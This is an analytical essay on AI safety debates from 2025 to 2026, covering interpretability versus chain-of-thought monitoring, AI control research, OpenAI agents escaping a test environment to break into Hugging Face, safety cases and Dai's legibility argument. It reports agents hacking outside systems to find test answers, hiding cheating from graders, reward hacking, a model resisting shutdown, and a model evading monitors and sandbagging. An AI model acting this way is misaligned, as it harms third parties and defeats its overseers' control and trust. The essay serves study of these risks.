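Nanda recommended combining many flawed methods. Some of these are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A second AI could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testers could edit this reasoning so that the model believes it is not being tested. They could also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

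Interpretability would supply other layers. A probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, takes so little computing power that a company could run it all the time and use slower, more accurate checks when it flagged something suspicious. Nanda thought reading the chain of thought was probably an easier way to make progress than interpretability for the first very powerful systems, which might be dangerous but not yet superintelligent.

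Three layers that each catch 90 per cent of sabotage attempts would together catch 99.9 per cent, the standard Nanda suggested, if they fail independently. A superintelligent system might well evade all three at once, so this calculation is much more reassuring for the systems that come before it.

### How "urgent" became "only"

Nanda originally opened his post by describing a common argument that interpretability is "the only reliable path forward for detecting deception in advanced AI", and gave Amodei's essay as one of many examples. He later added a note saying that, on closer reading, this was a stronger claim than Amodei explicitly made in the essay. He apologised for the mistake, said that he used to hold the view he was criticising, and changed the opening. He now cites Amodei there only for the claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

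| Claim | Amodei's essay | Nanda's view in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception | Does not make this claim | Wrong, though he once believed it |
| Interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose very advanced AI | Expects this within five to ten years | Unlikely for superintelligence without a breakthrough |
| A model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of its honesty | Agrees | Agrees, but thinks better tests could help a lot |
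| Developers should use interpretability alongside other methods | Agrees | Agrees |

A reader might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that Amodei trusted only interpretability. He had written that people would have to see inside models much more clearly to deal with the risks of misalignment, and he had dismissed outward behaviour as a test for deceit. The main text mentions using scans together with other techniques, but his plainest statement that interpretability is not the only tool is in the tenth of eleven footnotes. One commenter on Nanda's post was puzzled by it, because Anthropic had recommended a portfolio of approaches since 2023.

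In the earlier cases, researchers worried that the people claiming urgency were dismissing their work. Here, an interpretability specialist thought Amodei had claimed too much for the field.

After the correction, the two still disagreed about how reliable interpretability could become, though perhaps by less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 was a tool that detects most problems, while Nanda was arguing against expecting near-certainty. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that even a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive AI would be "incredibly helpful".

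Amodei and Nanda also seemed to disagree about whether interpretability was neglected. Amodei wrote that it got less attention than the constant release of new models, though it was arguably more important. Nanda argued in an interview with Wiblin that it was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, even though it still needed people. Interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Both could be right, because they were comparing it with different things. A student choosing between interpretability and a job making models more capable has good reason to listen to Amodei, while Nanda's advice is more relevant to one considering other alignment research.

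Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers were accustomed to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Amodei had also complained of resistance to the subject in universities. Supporters of other methods mostly replied by adding to Amodei's list of priorities. Siegel (2025), for example, agreed in *Diagnosing AI* that interpretability was important and called evaluations of behaviour indispensable. Siegel was writing for Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in testing models.

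### Google DeepMind lowers the target

By July 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious hope for interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking, was probably dead. Wiblin summarised the change in Nanda's view as a shift from a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to a high chance that it would be a medium-sized one.

His team's work had given him more respect for simple methods. In one experiment, a model told to solve some maths problems resisted being shut down, which looked like a desire to preserve itself. A colleague of Nanda's read the model's chain of thought, without using any interpretability tools, and found that the model was confused. It reasoned that it could not finish the problems if it was shut down, and sometimes considered whether the shutdown was part of the test. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown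 mattered more than finishing the task, it stopped resisting.

In December 2025, Nanda's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the team had moved over the past year from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, such as finding a fault that someone has planted in a model. These tasks have checkable results and stand in for the real goal. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only once those have failed.

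In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises when it is being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, had worked better there than more complex methods.

A different response to Amodei's deadline is to aim for less than a full understanding of models if that will not arrive in time. Proxy tasks also reduce the problem of ground truth, because people who plant a fault know the right answer. But a tool that finds planted faults may not find others.

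The team said that more researchers who shared its goals should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which does not imply that everyone should give up the older kind of work.

### Reading words that a model does not write

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read some of a model's unwritten reasoning. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), begins by comparing language models to the human brain. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, but they can describe some of it, control it and use it to reason. The researchers looked for a similar division in language models.

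A model does its calculations in layers, and at each layer it holds its working as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the list at the last layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a grid of numbers, J, for each layer, and then calculated

score for each word = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

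where W is the grid the model itself uses to turn its last list into scores for possible words, norm rescales the list, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest scores belong to the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later, even if it never says them in this case. Averaging over many prompts is important because it separates concepts the model could put into words from those it merely happens to be about to say. The researchers called the method the Jacobian lens.

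When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed thoughts of manipulation that the model's output did not mention. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

It also sometimes showed representations of "fake" or "fictional" when a model had recognised a test, and removing them could bring out hidden malicious tendencies. Leike had concluded that recognising tests played a fairly minor part in making Anthropic's models behave better. He may still be right about the average, but in some cases a model's good behaviour did depend on recognising the test.

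*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens reads. A model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when that part is suppressed, so the lens might miss a harmful habit that needs no deliberate reasoning.

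In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words like "honest" appeared in the lens. This is encouraging as a training method, but it comes close to what Amodei had warned against. An auditor who sees "honest" in such a model cannot treat it as independent evidence of honesty, because the training helped put it there. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they were affecting the model's behavior.

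### Astra's written reasoning

Written reasoning became harder to use while researchers were learning to read the reasoning that models don't write out. In the 2025 interview, Nanda had said that models thinking in English was extraordinarily convenient but also very fragile. Gizmodo noted that a mid-2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also described the chain of thought as valuable but fragile.

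On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

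These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide its intentions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and considered it better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A drop in flags is good news if the checks behind them are as sensitive as before. But half as many flags could also mean that the model misbehaves as often as it did and is caught half as often. Monitors can also see a model's actions, so this is less likely for something obvious, like deleting a file, than for quietly doing a task badly.

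Fortune (2026) reported a further concern about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These run some of the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. They were less worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

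A commenter who worked on containing untrustworthy AI had predicted something similar in reply to Nanda in May 2025. They agreed that people had overemphasized interpretability, but thought that reading the chain of thought might well fail on the models that most needed watching, because those models would reason in a form nobody could read. Astra does not go that far, but it weakens Nanda's suggestion that the chain of thought was easier to make progress on.

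### Whether research is keeping up with the deadline

The case for hurrying is stronger than it was in April 2025, when one reader called Amodei's dates aggressive. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Amodei wanted to see inside the models because of this kind of independence, whether or not it amounts to a "country of geniuses."

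The decline of written reasoning also makes interpretability more valuable, even if its tools do not improve. Suppose monitors that read the chain of thought catch 90 of every 100 attempts at sabotage, and an internal scan catches half of the rest, or five. If the monitors catch only 60, the same scan catches 20. OpenAI similarly thought its results underscored the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. This argument supports Amodei's call for more work and relies on Nanda's picture of several imperfect layers.

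The method has improved, but not as fast as new models have appeared. The Jacobian lens can reveal reasoning that a model does not write down, which developers need when the written reasoning becomes less informative. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about nine months old when the paper on it appeared. The lens found planted faults in two models, but this does not show what share of natural faults it would catch. Without that figure, Anthropic cannot show that it has met its 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. The paper also describes a workspace that operates within a single pass through a model's layers, so researchers would have to test the lens again on models that pass through their layers repeatedly.

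## The dispute over capability control, 2025 to 2026

Christiano ended his 2018 essay with a postscript on terminology. He treated alignment as one approach to what Bostrom had called the control problem. This approach meant preventing any difference between an AI's preferences and its operator's, and it excluded confinement, such as putting an AI "in a really secure box". Christiano thought there was a tentative consensus in favour of working on motives instead.

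That made sense for the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, which was unlikely to stay confined for long. But developers will first have to decide how to use much weaker systems, whose motives they may not be able to verify by testing or scanning. A company that wants to use such a model anyway, perhaps for safety research, needs precautions that work even if the model's motives are bad. Researchers call the study of these precautions AI control, which includes monitoring a model as well as limiting what it can access.

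In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu argued for moving people into control. He thought it was much more tractable than alignment, partly because people already know a lot about protecting secrets from untrustworthy insiders. He also expected productive use of early AI systems for alignment research to be an important part of the future going well. His claim is about the value of adding researchers to control, so it could be true even if control is not the biggest problem.

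### Wentworth's argument

In January 2025 John Wentworth, whose research on natural abstractions Soares had praised, published *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He argued that control would mostly prevent something that was never the main danger, not that it would fail.

In Wentworth's simple two-stage model, developers first build early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. They later build superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. Nobody knows how to solve these problems, so the hope behind control is that early AI will solve them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main advocates of control, had argued for concentrating on scheming, in which an AI secretly and deliberately works against its developers. He thought scheming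 was the main plausible way for the first dangerous or extremely useful systems to cause a catastrophe. Wentworth considered 2 to 20 per cent a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI would scheme successfully, but thought most of the danger came from what developers would build afterwards.

In the story he considered most typical, a company's alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team cannot test the answer without building the superintelligence, and all its experience is with weaker models. The company adopts the plan, lets its AI improve itself, and finds out too late that the plan does not work. The AI need not have intended this, and might just have found clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. Asking it to criticise its own proposal may not help, because arguments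 that sound good to these researchers are easier to find than a solution. The plan would still fail even if someone examined the AI and correctly concluded that it was not scheming.

One commenter asked whether developers would notice the problem by testing the AI on questions whose answers they could check, such as old puzzles in physics. Wentworth expected the same AI to make breakthroughs on those questions and still produce slop about alignment. He argued that training rewards whatever appeals to people's biases when they cannot check the answers. Leike reported that there was little progress in 2025 on tasks where success is hard to define, which fits this prediction.

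### The replies from defenders of control

Shlegeris accepted that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but found the argument "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20 per cent of all safety research effort. Stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research seemed to him robustly good, and he thought sceptics had some burden to show that people could ignore the problem. He admitted that he had never justified an estimate of its importance in detail, because that would require complicated forecasts of AI development.

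He also disputed that control was so narrow. He counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of the field, though control researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden disasters, which was technically simpler. In the same discussion, a defender of control argued that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI producing it was scheming. That seems right, since a scheming AI could put errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

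The best reply was that Wentworth had judged control against the wrong goal. Several defenders wanted early AI to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which could then take over the safety work. They did not expect early AI to align a superintelligence itself. Building such successors is an easier problem, though one defender thought it might still be very hard, perhaps mainly because of scheming. If the defenders are right, much of Wentworth's argument about slop no longer applies, because people would not have to judge a plan for something far beyond their experience. A sceptic agreed that this made the case for control much stronger, but was nervous about how much people would have to trust the successors once they stopped controlling them.

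Some critics raised objections that Wentworth had not. One argued that companies would use well-controlled AI to build superintelligence faster, so safety research would not catch up unless there was also a pause. Shlegeris replied that this objection applied to most alignment plans, and that control was not meant to be a complete plan. Another critic worried that by preventing small disasters, control might also prevent the alarm that would make people careful before a large one. A defender answered that control might catch an AI attempting something bad, which would give people a reason for alarm without the disaster.

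### How the division of risk changes the ranking

One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* supposed that the risk is 10 per cent in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second, which makes the chance of surviving both 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance of survival rises to 0.95 per cent. If the same money spent on alignment reduces the second risk to 98 per cent, the chance rises to 1.8 per cent. The commenter thought this led to the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion, since both investments would be well worth the money. But the gain from alignment is eighteen times as large, which supports Wentworth's conclusion if only one of them can come first.

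They do so because nearly all the risk is in the second stage. Suppose instead that the total chance of catastrophe, either from scheming by early AI or from bad alignment research that looks adequate, is 50 per cent. Another team working on control would remove a fifth of the risk from scheming, while one working on how to check AI research would remove only a tenth of the risk from bad research, because that problem is harder. The table gives the reduction in total risk, in percentage points, with the better choice in bold.

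| How the 50 points divide | One more control team | One more team on checking research |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming 10, bad research 40 | 2 | **4** |
| Scheming 20, bad research 30 | **4** | 3 |
| Scheming 30, bad research 20 | **6** | 2 |

In general, the control team does more good if

s > b ÷ (a + b)

where s is scheming's share of the total risk, a is the fraction of the scheming risk that a control team removes, and b is the fraction of the other risk that a team on checking research removes. Here a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so control comes first once scheming makes up more than a third of the risk. If the two problems were equally tractable, it would have to make up more than half.

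The second row shows that Wentworth could be right that most of the danger lies in bad research and still be wrong about where the next team should go. The first two rows could also differ only in how they label the same failures. If a quarter of the bad research in the first row was deliberate sabotage, Shlegeris would count those 10 points as part of the problem that control addresses. Two people could then agree about every way AI might go wrong and still rank the two fields in opposite orders.

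Neither Wentworth nor Shlegeris argued for a detailed division. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two disagreed about whether scheming by early AI was unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and that they had never debated that question.

### How people working on control took it

The title suggests that nobody should do control research, which is more than the argument supports. If control has little effect on the total risk, it should get a small share of researchers, but perhaps not zero. Shlegeris sensibly replied by proposing a specific share.

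Another commenter asked why Wentworth had singled out control, since reckless company leaders and researchers who fool themselves, both on his list of ways to fail, could defeat any kind of safety research. Wentworth replied that better technical understanding makes a field easier to manage and regulate, but he agreed that some other parts of AI safety had the same problems and left them for another discussion. The title therefore named only control, although Wentworth saw the same weakness in much of the work on current models.

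The discussion was still friendly. Shlegeris began his reply by thanking Wentworth. Wentworth had added a note saying that he disliked fights over other people's research and had written the post because people asked him to. One of the people who had asked disagreed with much of the post but said that talking to Wentworth had noticeably changed their view. The forum's moderators featured the post, and a year later a reader wrote that they still thought about it regularly when setting priorities.

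The two men were polite, but they still did not debate their main disagreement. Wentworth, who did not think every debate was worth having, eventually explained that he had not answered Shlegeris's reply because it "didn't really say much". He said he was commenting only because some people thought he was avoiding the argument.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with certain safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed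 suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

Containment obviously failed, but it is less clear that the agents had bad motives. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If the agents had misunderstood the limits of their task, this would be a failure of competence.

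OpenAI's findings in August make that explanation hard to accept. The models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and their chain of thought was highly explicit about this. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Still, a model that hides how it got an answer has some idea that the answer is not what its operator wanted, so it is not aligned by Christiano's definition.

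The bad motives seem to have come partly from bad specification. During training, one agent got hold of a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it exactly, and received a reward. Agents cheated like this, and probed the surrounding computer systems, more often over the training runs that led to the incident. Some tasks had no solution that OpenAI intended, so agents learned to look for other ways to succeed. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

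Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the break-in, had warned that persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. That warning was based on a different model, whose limited internal use OpenAI had paused after it behaved unexpectedly.

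People made mistakes too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had seen agents using the message board in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. California later sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested those claims, but the ignored warnings alone show that human error contributed to the failure, along with the models and the barriers around them.

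### A failure of containment, of motivation, or of both

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This is fair, because better containment would have protected Hugging Face but would not have stopped the agents from trying to cheat. Agents with better motives would not have exploited the weaknesses in the containment.

The two failures also multiply each other. Suppose a company runs a test 100,000 times, agents try to escape in one run out of a thousand, and 1 per cent of the attempts succeed, so one agent escapes. If careless training makes attempts twenty times as common, twenty escape with the same containment. If the agents also share what they learn, as they did in July, more of their attempts will succeed.

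The incident supports the main premise of control research. Before any customer had used the models, OpenAI was running them without being able to trust their motives, and a company with no part in the test suffered the consequences. As far as anyone knows, the agents were pursuing a better score rather than power. But precautions designed for a scheming model would still have helped, and Shlegeris had said in 2025 that control would address some threats that don't involve scheming.

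Wentworth can also find support in it. He had suggested that simple methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought, might still be enough to deal with scheming when it mattered. When OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the records of the July incident, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence, because the people who expanded the monitoring knew what had happened. The monitors had a better test in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This kind of monitoring may get harder, since OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than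 its predecessor's.

The cheating during training is also close to what Wentworth feared. Graders rewarded work that only looked successful, even on tasks with checkable results. They are likely to do worse with alignment research, where nobody can be sure what a correct answer looks like. But none of the agents in July was doing alignment research or trying to take over the world, so the incident provides little evidence about how the risk of catastrophe divides between the two paths.

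The independent evidence is also limited. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes most of the missed warnings and the training that encouraged the behaviour. Redwood, where Shlegeris works, also has a stake in control being seen as important. METR will now assess alignment and monitoring separately during OpenAI's largest training run of this kind.

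Other developers had similar accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations. Since three developers had such accidents, OpenAI's carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But nobody can calculate how often such escapes happen without knowing how many tests the developers ran.

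The commenter who had worried about losing the alarm caused by small disasters was right that such disasters can make people more careful. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its models and safeguards. Defenders of control could answer that a monitor might have given the same warning before the agents reached Hugging Face.

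### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

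The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should clean up their training tasks and penalise models for exploiting them, so that cheating does not earn a reward. For containment, they should repeatedly attack their own test environments to find weaknesses. For monitoring, they should watch models live, and be able to alert a person and pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

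A safety case of this kind evaluates whether the three are good enough together instead of ranking them. This approach suits problems whose failures multiply. Dung and Mai's warning about safeguards that fail together still applies. In July, the training that had made agents inclined to cheat had also taught them to probe their surroundings, so it weakened the containment as well. Wentworth's argument applies to the safety case itself, which can look adequate to its reviewers and still be wrong, especially if an AI helped write it.

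*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that containment and monitoring matter more during training, because developers are less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. The claim that containment is the most urgent problem may therefore be true of a model in training but no longer true of it a few months later.

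Late in 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people until developers can show that their safeguards are adequate. The first limit would prioritize people's ability to monitor a model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Defenders of control had already said that it could not be relied on for wildly superintelligent systems, so such a limit would keep control useful for longer. It would also provide something like the pause that one of their critics wanted. Researchers would still have to find out whether their alignment work during that time was any good.

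## Dai's argument against working on problems leaders already see, 2025

Like one critic of control research, Wei Dai worried that companies would use well-controlled AI to build superintelligence faster. In a comment on the page *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder. His short November 2025 post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applied similar reasoning to a large part of safety research.

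Dai said the idea came to him as he woke up, and that it explained why he had felt "inexplicably bad" about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's new job. Carlsmith had left the foundation Open Philanthropy and was about to join Anthropic, where he said he would help design Claude's character. Dai had repeatedly said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he decided that he had really wanted them to work on problems that hardly anyone could see.

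### How solving a problem could do harm

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. When a reader asked for examples of legible problems, he said that most AI companies would hold back a model that expressed a desire for human extinction or helped people build bioweapons. He thought the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI was probably "wokeness", so a problem can be legible without being serious.

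His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders will not wait for solutions to problems they do not understand, so an earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.
4. If the hidden problems could cause an existential catastrophe, the lost time may do more harm than the solution does good.
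5. Work on hidden problems does not bring deployment forward in this way, and making one understandable gives leaders a new reason to wait.

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. He thought that making a hidden problem highly legible was almost as good as solving it. He ranked making hidden problems legible above trying to solve them directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't know they have.

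Amodei had also argued from a deadline, but he took the arrival of powerful AI as more or less given, while Dai argued that safety researchers themselves affect when the deadline falls. Dai also appealed to neglect, since researchers and funders are likely to miss a problem that leaders cannot see. In comments elsewhere, Dai said he knew of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, who worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. He compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

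In the comments on his post, Dai added that a project can change from helpful to harmful. If somebody makes a hidden problem legible while other problems are still hidden, people who were right to work on it may bring deployment forward by continuing. He wanted organisations to watch for this and change direction instead of carrying on out of habit.

### A model with dates and probabilities

Suppose it is the end of 2026, and a company will have a very capable AI ready at the end of 2030. Its leaders know about one serious problem, that the AI might help a terrorist make a deadly virus. The company's present staff will solve this by 2034, and an extra team would solve it by 2030. The leaders do not understand a second problem, that the AI can corrupt its users' values, which Dai described to Christiano in 2018. A few outsiders are working on it. The chance that they have solved it rises by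 five percentage points a year, to 20 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2034. If the company deploys the AI before the second problem is solved, the result is a catastrophe.

If the leaders wait for a solution to the known problem, then without the extra team they will deploy in 2034, with a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome. By doing the work it was hired to do, the extra team brings deployment forward to 2030 and halves that chance to 20 per cent.

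If the leaders do not wait, they deploy in 2030 whether or not the known problem is solved. Suppose that problem, left unsolved, causes a catastrophe half the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 10 per cent without the team and 20 per cent with it, so the same work doubles the chance.

Let g be the probability that leaders wait, and d the probability that the known problem causes a catastrophe if they do not. Let e be the chance that someone has solved the hidden problem by the earlier date, and f the chance by the later one. Then

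change due to the team = (1 − g) × d × e − g × (f − e)

The first term is the harm the team prevents, and the second is the harm caused by the lost time. With the figures above, the result is 0.1 − 0.3g, which is negative if g, the chance that leaders wait, is more than one in three. The table compares this team with another that gets the leaders to understand the hidden problem by 2030. It shows the change in the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points.

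| Chance that leaders wait | Team that solves the known problem | Team that makes the hidden problem understood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | 0 |
| 10% | +7 | +6 |
| 33% | 0 | +20 |
| 50% | −5 | +30 |
| 100% | −20 | +60 |

The last column is based on the generous assumptions that the second team is certain to succeed and that leaders who wait will keep waiting until both problems are solved, which could take until 2046. If the team had only a one-in-ten chance of success, its figures would all be a tenth as large.

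In Dai's argument, solving a known problem becomes harmful mainly because of the first step, that leaders wait. But the extra years must also be useful, and the known problem must be what is delaying the company. If the AI will not be ready until 2034 anyway, or another visible problem will delay it until then, solving the virus problem early does not shorten the wait.

Dai's claim that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it also depends on how likely leaders are to wait. If they are certain to wait, either solving the hidden problem or explaining it to them makes a good outcome certain in this model. If they never wait, solving it by 2030 raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 50 per cent, while explaining it to them has no effect.

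Dai also thinks that there are many separate risks, and that short pauses may therefore be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. Suppose the company faces three independent hidden problems, each with the chances above. The chance that all three are solved is 0.8 per cent by 2030, 6.4 per cent by 2034, 21.6 per cent by 2038 and 51.2 per cent by 2042, so each four years adds more than the last. Bringing deployment forward from 2034 to 2030 now lowers that chance by at most 5.6 percentage points, instead of 20. Much less is at stake, but the extra team still does harm on balance if leaders have more than about a 7 per cent chance of waiting.

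In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that addressing some of these risks probably requires a pause of several decades. If so, the few years of delay lost by solving visible problems would rarely have been enough to save anyone. His case for explaining hidden problems is stronger than his case against solving visible ones, because only leaders who understand the hidden problems have a reason to wait decades.

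### Whether leaders would wait

Several readers rejected the first step. One, who called it "the halt assumption", pointed out that alignment was plainly unsolved and that nobody powerful was stopping. The Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy an AI even if someone showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. A third thought that people with the wrong incentives could miss obvious problems.

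Someone replied that current models aren't that dangerous. That is a fair point, since a company's willingness to release an embarrassing chatbot is weak evidence of what it would do with a model its leaders thought might kill them.

Dai himself answered by restating the argument in terms of problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment", whether or not leaders understand them. This makes the first step true by definition, but researchers then need to know which problems those are, and there may be very few.

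Carlsmith's new job may not involve a problem that would delay a release. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended character was poor. If the commenter is right, the document would be worse without Carlsmith, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Carlsmith's job, the example that prompted Dai's argument, would then belong in the top row of the table, where work on a known problem does the most good.

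The same commenter argued that the most valuable time to work on a danger is probably just before AI becomes capable enough to cause it. By then, researchers can demonstrate the danger in experiments, which makes it easier to study and explain. Dai had compared the two kinds of problem assuming they were equally tractable, but the commenter said they usually aren't.

### What companies did in 2026

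In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised. This supports Dai's first step, because any executive could understand the problem, particularly after agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and it stopped a planned release. It also fits his second step, because researchers who get the model to stay within its authorised scope will probably bring its release forward.

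But those researchers would also be fixing a fault that could be disastrous in a more capable system. In the model, d may be high, which makes their work more valuable if some other company would not wait. Shelving a release also removes only some of the danger. One of Dai's readers had noted that a catastrophe could begin while developers were still training or testing an AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

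Anthropic's decision in February is harder to reconcile with the first step of Dai's argument. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders understand the risks of AI better than most, so the risks were already legible to them, but whether they wait now depends partly on how close their rivals are.

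Holden Karnofsky defended the new policy as keeping the main aims of the old one, including pressure on the company to reduce risks and a chance to test safety practices. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading, disagrees, concluding that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. A company can always convince itself if the release is important enough. On that reading, a visible problem delays a release only until somebody inside the company writes a persuasive case, which may take much less time than solving the problem.

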